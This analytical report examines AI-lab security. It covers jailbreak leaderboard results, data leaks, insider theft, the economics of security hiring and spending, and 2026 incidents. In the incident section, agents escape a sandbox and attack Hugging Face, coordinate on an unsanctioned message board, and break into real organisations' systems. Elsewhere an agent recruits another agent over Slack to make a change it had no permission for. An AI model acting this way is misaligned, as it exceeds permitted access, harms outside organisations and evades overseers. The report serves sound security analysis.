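Google's Gemini came first in the Cybernews ranking but did badly in a very different test the same summer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether four leading models could be made to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks.

They built each attack by combining known techniques, and called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of these areas. They tested 1,000 random combinations, then 500 that experts helped design. The table shows the results for the week of 13 July 2026.

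| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These differences are too large to be chance and are strong evidence that xAI and Google had weaker safeguards against common attacks. The zeros are less conclusive. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. With more than 100 million combinations in the pool, that would leave at least 300,000 working jailbreaks undetected. Timm and colleagues also did not test adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's answers and can be more powerful.

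Despite its name, the leaderboard measures safeguards, not the protection of weights. xAI could have weak filters and carefully guarded weights.

### Exposed data, suppliers and insiders

It makes sense to group incidents by what failed, because a control that prevents one kind often does nothing about another.

OpenAI, like DeepSeek, has exposed data through its own mistake. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed payment details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline while it fixed the bug. People outside a company can also expose its keys. In July 2025, Krebs on Security reported that an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had leaked an API key for xAI. Developers can't stop everyone who holds a key from posting it,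 but they can limit the damage by making keys expire.

An AI company's data can also leak through its suppliers, even if its own systems are secure. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied the names and email addresses of some of its API customers from Mixpanel, a company it used for web analytics. The attacker didn't get into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. A few months earlier, Business Insider had found that anyone with the link could open documents that Scale AI, a data vendor, kept about confidential projects for Meta, Google and xAI.

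Insider cases usually become public through the courts. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. Google has far more security staff than any stand-alone AI lab.

In a rare public case of sabotage, the Chinese developer ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products.

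People who gain unauthorised access to models often use someone else's valid credentials. The outsiders who reached an unreleased Anthropic model used a contractor's access. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen API keys to make harmful images with OpenAI's technology on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said the group had collected exposed keys from public websites. Leaks of the kind Wiz looks for can therefore lead to misuse of a model, though in this case the group did not obtain a copy of it.

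### Agents that left their test environments

The most prominent incidents of 2026 involved companies' own agents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

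The sandbox was OpenAI's main barrier, and any monitoring it had didn't stop the agents before they reached another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to DesignRush's *Can You Trust These 7 AI Models?* (2026). The delay matters as much as the escape, because a lab that learns from the victim what its agents did has a serious gap in detection. OpenAI later paused part of its model training for two weeks, Axios reported in August.

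In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. They didn't need to escape the outside test environment because it was open to the internet, although their instructions said there was no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks the models were reckless in pursuing their task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

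The danger here was that a model might mistake real systems for part of a test. A more familiar problem, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

Anthropic found the incidents itself, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. A second layer of defence, such as live monitoring, was missing.

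Anthropic's claim that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" is fair when applied to model weights, because an open connection at a testing partner doesn't show how hard it would be to copy Claude's weights. The claim is a weaker defence of Anthropic's containment, because the company had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards and its own checks didn't catch what the models did.

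In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a better-sealed sandbox wouldn't have prevented this. When tests of unreleased models require internet access, Anthropic now plans to work out with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

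Anthropic asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to check that each task is solvable, since agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some still needed a manual review at the end of August. It was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR.

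Containment also depends on how often a model tries to escape. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment is evidence of the model's tendency to attempt escape but doesn't test the strength of a real sandbox.

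### Theft of model weights

As of December 2025, there appears to have been no publicly confirmed case of an intruder breaking into a leading lab and copying a closed model's weights. The record for 2026 is less certain, because investigations can take months and companies may keep the results private. The July incidents are a different kind of failure, in which agents accessed other organisations' systems.

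Weights have also leaked without hacking, after developers gave copies to people they couldn't control. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and somebody soon posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

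Another reason for caution is that Wiz found a token for about 1,000 private models but doesn't say whether anyone else had used it first. The company the token belonged to might not know either, especially if a thief's downloads looked like an employee's.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. If spies had stolen weights from two labs, and each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public within a year, there would still be a 64% chance (0.8²) of hearing about neither in that time. RAND's experts thought that top-tier state attacks rarely became public, and the reporting laws also have gaps.

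### Why incident counts can't rank companies

The number of incidents we hear about depends on how often people attack a company, how often they succeed, how many intrusions the company detects, and how many it discloses. The table shows two invented labs over a year.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks | 100 | 40 |
| Successful attacks | 5 | 6 |
| Intrusions detected | 4 | 2 |
| Incidents made public | 3 | 1 |

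An attack on Lab B has a 15% chance of succeeding, compared with 5% for Lab A, yet Lab A has three times as many public incidents. Lab A looks worse because it attracts more attackers, notices more of them and discloses more of what it finds. A famous lab with a valuable model will usually face more attacks than an unknown start-up, and a large company also has more employees, suppliers and software that can fail.

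Counts of a company's known security incidents can miss breaches it hasn't disclosed. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about AI technology. According to the New York Times, executives told staff that April but chose not to tell the public, partly because the hacker hadn't taken customer data. The breach didn't become public until July 2024.

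Public databases don't solve the problem, because most of their entries aren't about security. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 vendors and found that most public incidents were about content safety. A company's incident count can rise because its chatbot gives offensive answers, even if nobody has breached its systems.

One company's disclosure can also raise another's count of reported incidents, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic in July. A lab that didn't search its own records could have had the same incidents and reported none.

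## How hiring and spending relate to actual security capacity

Hiring more security staff, or spending more on them, doesn't automatically make a company harder to attack. Some hires only replace people who have left, and a growing company has more to protect. Research from other industries finds that firms often hire security staff after a breach, so a sudden increase in hiring can be a sign of a recent breach.

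### From postings to staff

The size of next year's security team depends on who stays and who arrives:

next year's team = current team × (1 − leaving rate) + postings × share filled × hires per filled posting

A lab can advertise many security jobs and still end the year with a smaller security team. Suppose it starts with 100 security staff, loses 15 of them during the year, and advertises 40 jobs. It has to fill 15 of those jobs just to replace the people who left. If it fills 30% of them, or 12, it ends the year with 97 people. If it fills all 40, it ends with 125.

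Denain and Hutcheson point out that one posting can also produce several hires. If the lab fills only 30% of its postings but hires three people for each one it fills, the team grows to 121. Outsiders can count postings and estimate the current team from staff profiles, but companies rarely publish the other three numbers. The equation also leaves out people who join without a posting, such as engineers who transfer from other teams.

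A security team can grow and still become a smaller part of the company. If the team grows from 100 to 125 people while the company grows from 2,000 to 3,000, its share of employees falls from 5% to 4.2%. Whether that leaves the team with too much work depends on how many of the other 975 new employees build systems that need protecting.

### Security hiring after data breaches

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of the link between breaches and security hiring. It combines about 200 million US job postings from 2010 to 2020 with public records of data breaches. It compares 1,435 firms that had suffered a breach with 87,628 that never had, over the six months before and after each first breach. The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unbreached firms from the change at breached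 ones to remove trends that affect both groups.

After a breach, firms became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise at least one security job in a given month. The effect grew from 1.3 points in the first quarter after the announcement to 3.4 points in the second. Breaches that involved hacking or card fraud had a larger effect, 3.6 points, while lost laptops and paper files had none. Postings for unrelated jobs didn't rise. These comparisons make it more likely that the breaches caused the extra security postings.

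After a breach, firms were also 2.1 points more likely to advertise legal or public relations jobs. Bana and colleagues call this a "symbolic" response because it deals with the consequences of a breach and not the weakness that allowed it. The label is somewhat unfair to legal hiring, since breached firms have real legal duties, but a company can spend heavily on its response to a breach without becoming more secure. Firms that faced a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches shifted towards security hires, which is mildly encouraging for AI labs, given how much attention they get.

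The effect would barely have shown up in security's share of job openings. In the six months after a breach, the average firm's security postings rose by 31%, but its total postings also rose, by 26%. At those rates, a security share of 2.5% would have risen to only about 2.6%.

Bana and colleagues also used a broad definition of security jobs that includes database administrators and network support specialists, so some of the increase may be ordinary IT hiring. They couldn't tell whether the postings led to hires or whether firms brought in outside contractors. The effect was clear for private firms but not for listed ones, though the breached group included only about 110 listed firms.

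Revelio Labs' *How Do Data Breaches Impact Hiring?* looked at 48 of the largest breaches over ten years and similarly found that companies often hire security professionals only after a breach. Revelio Labs sells workforce data, and very large breaches are not typical, so the study by Bana and colleagues is a better guide to the size of the effect.

### Why extra security can follow weakness

If breaches lead to hiring, comparing breach rates at firms that are and aren't hiring can make security staff look useless or harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms had a breach last year, and half of those firms now advertise security jobs, compared with 20% of the others. Then 50 of the 230 firms that are advertising had a breach (22%), as did 50 of the 770 that aren't (6%). The firms that are hiring are more than three times as likely to have had a breach, even if every new hire makes a firm safer.

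*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki et al., 2026) compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of five basic security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each organisation covered with at least one security product.

In 2018, before the attacks, future victims covered an average of 1.54 functions and the other firms 1.51. By 2022, the averages were 2.42 and 1.93. A researcher who looked only at 2022 might wrongly conclude that the products don't work, because victims had broader protection than other firms.

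The similar starting points also show that product counts are a limited measure of security. Either the attacks were largely luck, or the victims had weaknesses that a list of their products didn't reveal.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to separate the effect of precautions from firms' responses to attacks. They used an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021 that asked about 20 security controls. In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents. This may be partly because firms added controls after an attack. Large firms with a lot to steal also attract more attackers and buy more protection.

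Gandal and colleagues needed a reason for firms to adopt controls other than recent attacks, so they used a 2017 government security directive. They compared 384 firms that said they had fully implemented it with 609 that knew about it but hadn't. After this adjustment, firms with more controls had fewer incidents. For the firms at highest risk, adopting all six basic controls, including two-factor login and up-to-date software, cut the estimated chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%.

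Firms that implemented the directive had 15.8 controls on average, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had an incident, against 49%. If the 1.1 extra controls explained the whole 7-point difference, each control would lower the incident rate by about 6 points. That is a large effect, and probably an overestimate, because firms that follow government directives may also be better run in other ways. If better management explained 3 of the 7 points, the effect of each control would fall to less than 4 points. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with, so an "incident" wasn't necessarily a breach.

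These studies support buying basic protection before an attack instead of after one. They provide less evidence about staffing. Hajizada and colleagues counted products, Gandal and colleagues counted controls, and Bana and colleagues counted job advertisements but didn't track whether the firms later had fewer breaches. It's reasonable to think more staff help, since somebody has to run the controls, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

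### Symbolic and substantive security

Buying a security tool is also different from using it properly. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied this difference using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It measured a hospital's investment by counting its security technologies, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners, not its spending or staff.

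They distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, which is mainly for show. Their example of symbolic adoption is a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window but no alarm.

Across all the hospitals, more security technology was associated with more breaches. Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The link between technology and breaches grew stronger each year in the group they labelled symbolic, but levelled off after about a year in the group they labelled substantive. The gap between the groups' modelled chances of a breach grew from 0.3 percentage points in 2005 to 37.8 points in 2013.

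Angst and colleagues tested whether breaches were causing the purchases by changing which year's figures came first, and the results hardly differed. More seriously, they never observed whether a hospital used its tools properly. They grouped the hospitals by breach history, so it is not surprising that one group had more breaches. They interpreted that group as symbolic because its members tended to be smaller, for-profit and slower to adopt new technology, but these hospitals may have lacked money or skilled staff.

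If the symbolic hospitals' chance of a breach was at least 37.8%, they also can't have made up much more than 5% of the total, because only 121 of 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a breach in 2013. The count of breaches is debatable too, because Angst and colleagues treated every hospital in a group as breached when the parent organisation was. This gave them 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson had found 234. According to Gandal and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson also found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have another one.

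The idea of symbolic adoption is more useful than the exact figures. An AI company can list a control that its staff routinely ignore. Anthropic admits to something similar in its checks on training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Automated monitors flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This was more a quality control problem than a security one, though Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to its July incidents. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't have helped much if they had dismissed the same warnings.

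### How much a company has reason to spend

The best-known economic model of security spending comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published it in 2002. A company chooses how much to spend, *z*, to reduce the chance of a breach. In one version of the model, the chance after spending *z* is:

S(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β

Here *v* is the chance of a breach with no extra spending, and α and β describe how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar reduces the chance by less than the one before. If a breach would cost the company *L*, its expected loss without extra spending is *v* × *L*. The company should choose the *z* that minimises S(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*, which is the remaining expected loss plus the extra spending.

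For example, suppose a company has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is $100 million. Let α be 0.04 for each million dollars spent, and β be 1.

| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to the company | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $25 million | 10% | $50 million | $75 million |
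| $50 million | 6.7% | $33 million | $83 million |
| $75 million | 5% | $25 million | $100 million |

The company does best to spend $25 million, a quarter of its expected loss, and accept a 10% chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb showed that for the two families of functions they studied, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. This is a ceiling, not a recommended budget, and other economists have since constructed functions for which the best amount exceeds it.

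In the other family, the chance of a breach is *v*^(α*z* + 1), and a company may do best to spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable assets. With the same α, spending $25 million cuts a 20% chance of a breach to 4%, which is well worth the money. The same spending cuts a 95% chance only to about 90%, which saves the company less than $24 million in expected losses. In that case its cheapest option is to spend nothing. A small security budget might therefore mean that a company faces little danger, or that it considers the danger too great to reduce at a reasonable price. If a lab believes that a determined state will get in whatever the lab does, it has a financial reason to stop at defences against criminals.

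The company in the table also ignores harm to other people. Suppose a stolen model would cause $1.5 billion of damage to outsiders, on top of the company's own $500 million loss. The best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, would be $75 million, three times what the company would choose. But spending that much would leave the company no better off financially than spending nothing, because most of the benefit would go to others. Bana and colleagues cite the economist Rahul Telang for the same argument, that firms minimise their own losses and not society's.

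Even a firm's own losses are often small. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the cost of a cyber event at about 0.4% of a firm's revenue, compared with perhaps 5% lost to fraud. Firms may therefore lack a strong incentive to spend more, but RAND also raises the possibility that they already spend the right amount. That is plausible for a shop that loses some customer records, but much less so when a theft could hurt many people who have no dealings with the company.

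These figures also don't apply well to the theft of model weights, which might be a lab's most valuable asset. A lab therefore has more incentive to protect its weights than an ordinary firm has to protect its customer list. But that incentive is still too weak if a thief could use the model for cyberattacks on other people.

A lab can't use the model to decide how much to spend, because nobody knows *v*, *L* or α for the theft of a frontier model. The assumption of steadily diminishing returns may also be wrong for the strongest attackers. If a state has five ways in, closing the first four may reduce the risk of theft only slightly, and most of the benefit may come from the money spent on closing the fifth.

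### What carries over to AI companies

Staff numbers are a worse guide to security capacity at AI labs than at hospitals and ordinary firms, partly because labs can reassign people quickly. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its security team may have grown faster that way than through a year of normal recruitment, without any new job postings. Part of the increase was temporary, so counts of the team in May and September could have differed greatly.

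Labs also use their own models for security work. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes one of the company's first security automations, a tool that reads the design of a new project and looks for weaknesses. It saved the team that had done this work most of its time. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says teams can now approve their own launches if Claude rates the risk as low enough. Brockman's account of AI triage at OpenAI describes a similar change. In both cases, the same number of people can do more security work.

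The security workload has also grown. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of engineers stayed the same and the security team grew by 25%, each member would have 6.4 times as much code to protect. Automated review fills some of that gap. The share of code changes that receive a substantive review comment has risen from 16% to 54%, and Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

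Those figures are promising but incomplete. If the number of code changes also rose eightfold, the number without a substantive comment rose more than fourfold, though many of those changes may not have needed one. A comment also doesn't mean that a flaw was found and fixed, and review would still have missed two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents. Anthropic sells the tools that Clinton describes, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

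AI agents also create security work. Clinton describes an agent that could investigate incidents but had no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack and asked it to make the change. A human review step stopped the attempt. Anthropic concluded that setting an agent's limits requires considering which other agents it can reach. A company that replaces some of its analysts with agents therefore needs people who can design and check those limits.

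Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, which by spring 2026 it was producing faster than it could check. In April it stopped all changes to them for roughly a month while it rebuilt the process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Pausing production let the existing staff catch up, though more reviewers might also have helped.

That pause also shows why a security team's authority matters. A team of 50 that can delay a launch may protect a company better than a team of 100 that can only write warnings. This fits research by Liu and colleagues, cited by Bana and colleagues, which found that centralised control of IT reduced the risk of data breaches. Job postings sometimes mention such authority, but the best evidence is a case where a company used it despite a setback to its own work, as Anthropic did when it delayed training a new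 model to improve its security.

Security capacity also depends on seniority. One experienced engineer who redesigns how staff get access to model weights may improve security more than ten junior analysts who monitor a badly designed system for misuse, but the staff equation counts each person equally.

It also counts people from the day they arrive. When the team in the example grows to 125, 40 of its members are new. If a newcomer does half as much useful work as an experienced colleague in the first year, the team has the capacity of 105 experienced people. If each newcomer also takes up a tenth of a colleague's time, that falls to 101, barely more than at the start. The full benefit comes in the following year, if the new staff stay. Since there is also a delay before a firm advertises the jobs, a company that starts hiring because of a breach may take more than a year to become noticeably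 stronger.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough for a rough comparison between hiring and later events.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | About 8% of employees in May 2024 and 5.2% in May 2025, perhaps on different definitions | No published figure |
| Security openings in 2026 | Very roughly 5% of the total in March | 4.9% of the total on 23 August |
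| Main containment failure disclosed in July 2026 | Models broke into three organisations from a partner's test environment | Agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face |
| Who found it | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incident | Hugging Face |

The evidence doesn't support the claim that the fall in Anthropic's security share caused the incidents. The number of security staff may have risen even as the share fell, and the incidents happened in an outside test environment that Anthropic had overlooked in its big security effort. More people with the same priorities might have overlooked it too.

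OpenAI's figure is even harder to use because the count of its openings comes from the month after the incident, so some of those openings could be a response to it. If OpenAI behaves like the firms that Bana and colleagues studied, most of the response would have come between October and December. Testing this would require counts from before July and from the end of the year, collected the same way.

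The two companies also had a similar share of job openings in security, and agents from both broke into outside systems, so comparing them is little help in judging whether more security hiring reduces incidents. Even if one company had hired far more and had fewer incidents, that would prove little, because with only two companies there is a 50% chance that the one that hired more would have fewer incidents by luck.

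A proper test would need far more data. If a large security team cut the yearly chance of a serious public incident from 20% to 10%, detecting that reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 200 company-years with large teams and 200 with small ones. Ten frontier labs would need 40 years to produce that much data, and by then the labs and their attackers would have changed greatly.

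Even a few cases can disprove the claim that adding staff guarantees good security. Anthropic moved many engineers into protective work and still left an important gap. Neither company's record shows how many security staff a lab needs.

### Measures closer to capacity

Companies could publish figures that relate more directly to whether an attack would succeed.

One measure of security capacity is the time a company takes to detect an intruder, counted from the start of the intrusion. It is most useful when compared with the time a theft would take. If copying a model's weights takes 23 days at the permitted transfer speed, detecting the thief in two days should prevent most of the loss, but 30 days is too late. The usual average covers only the intrusions a company finds, so a company that catches nine intruders within a day and never notices the tenth will still report an average of a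 day or less. Planned tests avoid this problem because the testers know when they got in.

Another measure is the number of people who can access model weights, and how many have that access all the time. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance of losing at least one is 63% with 200 accounts and under 10% with 20. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access, but not how many there were or how many remain. The count should include accounts used by software and agents. A company should also give the number and not just the share of staff, since 40 people are 2% of a company of 2,000 but only 0.8% of a company of 5,300.

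Red-team results are the closest thing to a direct test of security capacity. A useful summary would include how much time and money the attackers had, what access they started with, how far they got and whether anyone noticed. If a red team fails to reach the model weights in two weeks, that is some evidence that the company can keep out criminals, but very little evidence that it can keep out a state that can spend a year trying.

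The same approach works for automated defences. Clinton says Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past its AI code reviewers before trusting them, but he doesn't say how often the reviewers catch them. Even a perfect score should be reported with the number of changes tested, because reviewers that caught all 50 planted changes could still be missing up to about 6% of such changes. Real attackers may also use tricks that the testers didn't think of.

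Overdue fixes show whether a company acts on what it already knows. The simplest measure is the number of serious flaws past the company's own repair deadline, along with the age of the oldest. Tracking overdue fixes matters more as AI finds flaws faster. If a team can fix 120 flaws a month and a new scanner raises monthly discoveries from 100 to 400, the backlog will grow by 280 a month. Brockman says OpenAI doesn't want its models simply to produce more findings for people to check, and that it aims to shorten the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it, but he doesn't say how long that takes.

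Publishing the number of overdue fixes and their median age would help customers and investors judge how well a company's security team is coping, without showing attackers where the flaws are. A company could improve these figures by extending its deadlines or classifying serious flaws as minor, so an outside auditor should check the definitions. Collecting the data shouldn't be difficult. Clinton says Anthropic's security team already watches a dashboard with key metrics from all its security processes.
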